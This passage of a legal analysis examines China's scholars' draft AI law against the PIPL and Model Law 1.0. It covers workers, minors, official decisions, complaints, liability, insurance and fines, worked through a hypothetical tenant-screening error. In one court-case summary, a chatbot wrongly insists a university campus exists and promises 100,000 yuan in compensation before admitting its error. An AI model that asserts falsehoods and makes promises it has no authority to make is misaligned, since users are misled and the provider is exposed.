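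Article 37's rule on dismissals probably wouldn't have helped any of the three, because the companies, rather than AI, decided to replace them. The article's opening sentence prohibits employers from misusing AI to infringe workers' rights, but a court would still need labour law to decide whether a dismissal infringed them. The dismissal rule would matter if, for example, software rated a warehouse worker's performance and automatically ended the contract.

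The rulings don't stop companies from automating jobs either, but they make it more expensive to do so without retraining workers or offering them reasonable alternatives. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) reports that the Hangzhou ruling was designated a model for future cases, and Zhou's lawyer says that workers are now more willing to sue. Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell University, is less hopeful. He told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

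### Minors, older people and others who need help

Article 38 would make developers and providers consider the needs of groups it treats as digitally disadvantaged, such as minors and the elderly. Companies would have to offer them "sustained, stable, inclusive" services, improve AI's ability to detect cybercrime and help older people use AI safely. Oddly, the article also counts all women as digitally disadvantaged, and the draft doesn't explain what companies should do differently for them.

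The rules for minors are more concrete. Companies would have to build features specifically to protect minors, guide them in using AI correctly, and avoid content or features that encourage addiction or harm their physical or mental health. Caixin puts 26.4% of China's generative AI users, about 159 million people, at age 19 or younger, so these duties would affect a large part of the market.

Since 2023, Article 10 of the generative AI measures has required chatbot providers to take effective steps to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on or addicted to their services, according to the translation on CYRILLA, an online database. The draft would cover more kinds of AI and more kinds of harm, but it doesn't require age checks, time limits or parental controls, so a company could add a basic "youth mode" and claim to have complied. The PIPL is more exact about data. Its Article 31 requires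 a parent's or guardian's consent to process the personal information of children under 14. That rule doesn't cover a 15-year-old, who would depend more on the draft's Article 38.

Article 39 would require easy-to-use interfaces. Where a service involves an individual's significant interests, the provider would also have to offer help and skills training. This could be useful to an older patient whose hospital moves its appointments to an AI system, although an online tutorial might be enough to comply. The draft also does not specify how long a "sustained" service must last. Model Law 1.0 would at least make providers publish their plans 30 working days before shutting a service down, which would give a blind person who relies on an AI reading tool some time to find another.

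### Decisions by officials, courts and doctors

The draft would restrict AI most firmly in public decisions and medicine. Articles 69, 70 and 72 would let administrative bodies, courts and medical professionals use AI-based decisions only as a reference. These limits would apply even to minor decisions, and even if the person affected didn't invoke the general right to refuse an automated decision. A welfare office could use AI to flag a suspicious claim, but an official would have to decide whether to stop the payments.

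"Reference" is still a vague term, so an official's review could be as nominal as the loan officer's glance at a score. The draft doesn't require officials to record their own reasons. Article 70 also allows "users" to stop interacting with AI in judicial work at any time. If "users" includes litigants, someone filing a claim through a court chatbot could insist on dealing with a clerk. If it means the court, the right belongs to court staff instead.

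Article 72 would also require anyone who uses AI to provide medical services to hold the appropriate licences. This clearly covers a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A company whose chatbot answers questions about a rash would probably argue that it offers general information, and the draft doesn't distinguish that from a medical service.

Article 76 concerns social credit, China's collection of schemes for rating how reliably people and companies meet their obligations. AI scoring would have to be used to improve credit assessment and risk management, and it could not infringe people's legitimate rights, including equal access to public services. A city therefore shouldn't be able to use an AI-generated score to keep a child out of a public school. But the article covers only the use of AI, so it wouldn't apply to a blacklist that officials compile by hand.

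The protections against the state are weakest when an official ignores them. Under Article 84, a higher authority or an AI regulator would order the offending body to correct its conduct, and the people responsible would face internal discipline. The article doesn't give the affected person a claim. This approach is common in Chinese drafting, and also appears in Article 68 of the PIPL and Article 70 of Model Law 1.0. Someone who lost welfare payments because of an AI error would have to challenge the decision under general administrative law, and Article 84 wouldn't entitle them to know whether anyone had been disciplined.

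## Complaints, lawsuits and compensation

Suppose a letting agency in Shanghai uses an AI service to screen tenants. The service confuses an applicant, Chen, with another woman of the same name who owes two years' rent, and the agency turns Chen down. She spends 20,000 yuan on temporary accommodation and then rents a flat that costs 60,000 yuan more over the year, so she loses 80,000 yuan. The agency is the user of the AI, the company behind the service is its provider, and Chen is an affected person.

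### Complaining to the company

Article 40 of the scholars' draft would require the provider to run a convenient, fast channel for requests and to give reasons within a reasonable time if it refused one. Chen could sue if the provider refused her request or didn't act promptly. She would probably complain first to the agency, since that is the company she dealt with. But Article 40 binds only providers, so it wouldn't require the agency to answer her or pass the complaint on.

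Article 50 of the PIPL already gives people a similar procedure against any personal information handler, which would include the agency. It mentions a lawsuit only after a refusal, so the draft would help people whose requests a company ignores. The draft would also cover requests that don't involve personal data.

Chinese judges and scholars have disagreed about whether someone must make a request to the company before suing under the PIPL. The wording of Article 50 favours requiring a request first when the person only wants the company to do something, such as correct a record. A claim for money under Article 69 doesn't require the company to have refused a request. The draft's similar wording wouldn't settle the question, so Chen should first send both companies a dated written request, which takes little effort and gives her evidence.

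Chen could also complain to a regulator. Under Article 60 of the draft, regulators would accept complaints about any AI product, while Article 31 of the Model Law 1.0 that DigiChina published covers only unlawful activity involving AI on the negative list. Under either text, the regulator could order corrections and impose fines, but its listed powers do not include awarding her compensation.

### Who has to prove what

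Chen would seek compensation mainly under Article 85. A provider of ordinary AI is liable if its product causes damage and it has failed to meet its duties under the law. The article doesn't assign the burden of proof for ordinary AI, so Chen would normally have to prove that failure. A provider of critical AI is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. In both cases, Chen must show that she lost money and that the AI caused the loss.

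The PIPL presumes fault more widely than the scholars' draft. Under Article 69, any handler whose processing infringes someone's rights in personal information and causes damage must prove that it was not at fault, however simple the technology. The article also bases compensation on the person's loss or the handler's gain, and lets the court set a sum if it can't determine either. The draft has no rule for calculating damages.

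Article 66 of Model Law 1.0 measures damages in much the same way. Its fault rule covers all AI and applies to developers as well as providers. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, describes the Model Law as centralised and precautionary and the scholars' draft as flexible and tiered. The liability rules broadly fit that description.

But Article 66 may help claimants less than it seems to. It makes a company liable for failing to meet its obligations unless the company proves that it was not at fault. Read literally, it would require Chen to prove a breach first, just as she would for ordinary AI under the scholars' draft, and would then give the company an extra defence that Article 85 doesn't mention. A judge could avoid this result by requiring the company to prove from the start that it had complied, which is probably closer to what the drafters intended.

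Xu Rongling (2025), of the Internet Governance Institute in Hangzhou, objects to tying compensation to risk categories at all. Xu argues in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* that this confuses administrative law with tort law, where liability should depend on the kind of right harmed.

The draft's definition of critical AI partly supports this objection. A chatbot's underlying model could qualify because of its size and computing power, so its provider might have to prove it wasn't at fault for a bad restaurant recommendation. A small screening service could keep Chen from getting a home and still count as ordinary AI. But Chen can't see how the service works in either case, which seems a good reason to presume fault whenever AI informs an important decision about a person.

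An employee who knew that the service matched people by name alone would be a valuable witness, but the scholars' draft doesn't protect whistleblowers. Zhou and colleagues list whistleblower protection as a new feature of Model Law 3.0, but they don't explain in their summary who would qualify or what employers would be barred from doing. Because the provider controls the evidence, a court could also help Chen by requiring it to explain the match, as the Beijing court did in Tang's case.

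### How courts have ruled on AI output

The Hangzhou Internet Court applied the ordinary fault rule in a recent case about false information from a chatbot. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) describes the case as China's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination". In June 2025, a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and received inaccurate information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot replied that the campus did exist and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if this was wrong. After Liang supplied the university's admissions information, the chatbot replied that it had made a mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

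The court held that the chatbot's promise was not binding. An AI has no legal personality, and the company had neither used the chatbot to make promises nor indicated that it would honour them. Liang also had no sufficient reason to rely on a randomly generated offer.

As for the false information, the court treated the chatbot as a service and rejected the strict liability that applies to defective products. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose or workable quality standard, that its answers are not usually highly dangerous, and that the provider can't adequately foresee or control them. It also worried that strict liability would hold back the industry.

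Liang complained only of financial loss, so the court looked for a breach of a duty of care. It held that providers must strictly screen out content prohibited by law, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The company had placed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents before answering. Liang had no evidence of any loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected Liang's application decisions. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

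Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, says in Zhejiang Fazhi Bao that a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates prohibited content, but only has to make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy.

Providers have also lost under a fault rule. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan after its image service generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The company had no complaints channel, didn't warn users about infringement and didn't label its images clearly. This was a copyright case, but those failings would be relevant to other claims.

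The scholars' draft probably wouldn't have changed the result for Liang, because a plaintiff must still show a loss even when fault is presumed. Chen has a stronger case. A tenant-screening service has a specific purpose, and its provider can test whether it identifies the right person, so the Hangzhou court's first reason for leniency doesn't apply. A warning on the agency's screen wouldn't help Chen either, since Chen never sees it.

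### Chen's claim under each text

| | What Chen must prove | The provider's best defence | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars' draft, ordinary AI | Loss, causation and a breach of the provider's duties | It did the required checks, and the law doesn't guarantee correct records | Uncertain |
| Scholars' draft, critical AI | Loss and causation | It took reasonable care to identify people | 80,000 yuan unless it proves this |
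| PIPL | An infringement of her data rights, loss and causation | The same | 80,000 yuan unless it proves this |
| Model Law 1.0 | Loss, causation and, on a literal reading, a breach | It was not at fault | 80,000 yuan if she can show a breach |

If the service is ordinary AI, Chen would have difficulty finding a duty that the provider has broken. Article 45 requires accurate training data, but it binds developers, and the error may have come from retrieving the wrong person's file rather than from training. Article 46 is more promising because it requires providers to ensure that their products' functions are safe and stable. Chen could argue that a service that can't tell two people apart doesn't meet this requirement, though the provider might reply that one error doesn't make a product unstable. If the provider then refused to explain the decision, it would breach Article 35, but the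 refusal would come too late to have caused most of her loss.

The rule for critical AI would remove this difficulty, but Chen can't choose whether it applies. Under Zhang and colleagues' Article 62, regulators would identify critical AI and announce the results. They might leave out tenant screening, as with credit scoring.

Chen would do best under the PIPL, which is already in force. Article 8 requires handlers to ensure the quality of personal information so that inaccurate data doesn't harm people. A provider that matched applicants by name alone would struggle to show that it was not at fault, because it could have used their identity card numbers. If the provider and the agency jointly decided how to process her data, Article 20 would make them jointly and severally liable, so she could recover the full 80,000 yuan from either.

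Article 85 would often add little for an individual whose data is involved. It could cause problems if a provider argued that a newer law specific to AI should displace the PIPL's presumption of fault. Article 86, on users, doesn't apply where other laws assign liability differently, but Article 85 has no such exception. A bill could solve this by stating that people keep their claims under the PIPL.

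### Claims against other companies

Under Article 86, the agency would be liable if it was at fault, for instance if Chen had pointed out that her date of birth didn't match and its staff had ignored her. Liu and Ma argue that people who use generative AI should usually check its results. A developer or provider that had failed in its own duties would bear "corresponding" liability, which suggests separate shares. If a court held the agency responsible for a quarter of the loss, the agency would owe 20,000 yuan and the provider 60,000. Chen would bear the risk that either couldn't pay its share.

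Article 87 covers users who deliberately misuse AI services. For example, a woman whose former partner makes fake videos of her with an AI service could notify the provider, which would have to forward the notice to him promptly and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing his account. If the provider delayed, it would share liability with him for any additional harm caused by the delay. If it knew or should have known what he was doing and failed to act, it would share liability for the harm he caused.

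Her notice would have to include preliminary evidence and her real identity, and the article doesn't let the provider remove her details before forwarding it. This could deter someone who is being stalked. The procedure is also designed for wrongdoing by users, so it doesn't suit a case where a chatbot invents a crime in reply to an innocent question about someone. Article 85 would suit that case better. Existing rules leave some doubt about the provider's role, because the 2023 measures on generative AI define these companies as service providers but also hold them responsible as content producers.

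Cheng Ying supports a notice procedure of this kind in 杨 and colleagues. Model Law 3.0 also has a "safe harbour", which limits a company's liability if the company meets certain conditions. Zhou and colleagues present it as a way to balance innovation with accountability when the cause of harm is uncertain or several parties are involved. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reports that an updated proposal would strengthen protection for generative AI providers. That proposal is almost certainly version 3.0, which came out a few days before the article. A safe harbour could leave victims without compensation if it protected a company that had ignored obvious risks.

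Article 88 would let someone injured by a defective AI product claim compensation from the manufacturer and seller. If the provider was also the manufacturer and seller, the victim could choose between the AI law and ordinary product liability, which generally doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was at fault. In 杨 and colleagues, Han gives self-driving cars and surgical robots as typical AI products. Chen's claim concerns an online service, so after the Hangzhou ruling she probably couldn't use this route.

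She would also find it hard to sue the company whose foundation model the service uses. Article 90 places liability on whoever builds on the model. The model's provider shares that liability only if it failed to act when it knew or should have known that its customer was using the model for illegal activities. Even then, providers of open-source models are exempt. Unlike the draft's general exclusion, this exemption doesn't require the model to be free of charge. Han argues that open-source providers can't control later uses. That is a reason not to make them monitor everyone, but it doesn't justify protecting a company that knows about a particular abuse and could stop it, for example because it also hosts the abuser's copy of the model.

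### Insurance and punitive damages

If a court found the provider liable for the whole 80,000 yuan and the provider's insurance covered 50,000, Article 91 would let Chen claim the 50,000 directly from the insurer. The provider would owe her the remaining 30,000, which she might never receive if it were bankrupt. The draft would make direct claims easier than they are under the current Insurance Law, which usually allows them only if the insured company neglects to ask its insurer to pay the injured person.

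Article 91 doesn't expressly require anyone to establish the provider's liability first, but an insurer would surely insist on it. The draft only encourages companies to buy insurance, so Chen might find that the provider has none. If it does have a policy, Article 44 would let the insurer inspect the provider's safety measures, where their contract allowed it, and ask for a higher premium if the provider neglected them.

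Chen might get more than her loss under Article 89, which provides for punitive damages in serious circumstances when a wrongdoer knows of significant safety risks and does nothing. A provider that had received dozens of complaints about confused identities and kept selling the service might qualify, if a court accepted that such mix-ups are a "safety" risk. The article sets no multiple. If the court added a sum equal to her loss, for example, Chen would receive 160,000 yuan in total. China's consumer law is more predictable because it sets damages for fraud at three times the price paid.

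### Group claims and fines

If the service had confused thousands of applicants, few might think a lawsuit worth the trouble. Article 92 would let prosecutors, consumer organisations and other bodies chosen by regulators sue on behalf of the public. Article 70 of the PIPL and Article 67 of Model Law 1.0 are similar. But Article 92 covers only the provision of AI, so prosecutors couldn't use it against a large employer that misused software it had bought. They could sue that employer under the PIPL if it had unlawfully processed many people's data.

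Regulators could also fine the provider, though the money would go to the state. Article 82 of the draft sets the maximum for serious violations at 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Article 66 of the PIPL also uses a 5% rate, while Model Law 1.0 uses 4%. The percentage limit allows fines on large companies to exceed the fixed sum. In 2022, for example, China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan under the PIPL and two other laws. If a company can't afford both a fine and compensation for the same conduct, the Civil Code gives priority to compensation.

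Under the draft, regulators would first respond to less serious violations by issuing a warning and confiscating illegal income. They would fine a company only if it refused to correct its conduct, and the fine could not exceed 1 million yuan. Article 83 would have regulators consider factors such as how long the violation lasted, the company's size and its efforts to limit the harm.

Article 93 would let regulators reduce or waive penalties for a company that has an effective compliance system, cooperates with the investigation, corrects the problem and accepts punishment. Developers and providers could also receive lighter criminal penalties. In a work by 杨 and colleagues, Zhang defends this as a way to take account of companies' compliance burden.

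A company could escape punishment for a serious violation because it has good paperwork. The draft requires the compliance system to be "effectively" implemented but doesn't explain how to judge that when the system has just failed to prevent a violation. Article 69 of Model Law 1.0 would at least require an evaluation against effectiveness standards. Large companies would benefit most, since they can afford compliance departments. Cheng Ying warns in the same collection that small AI companies often know little about the rules and that treating all companies alike can favour large competitors.

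Article 93 applies only to penalties, so it wouldn't reduce what the provider owed Chen. But the provider could use its compliance records in her lawsuit as evidence that it had met its duties.
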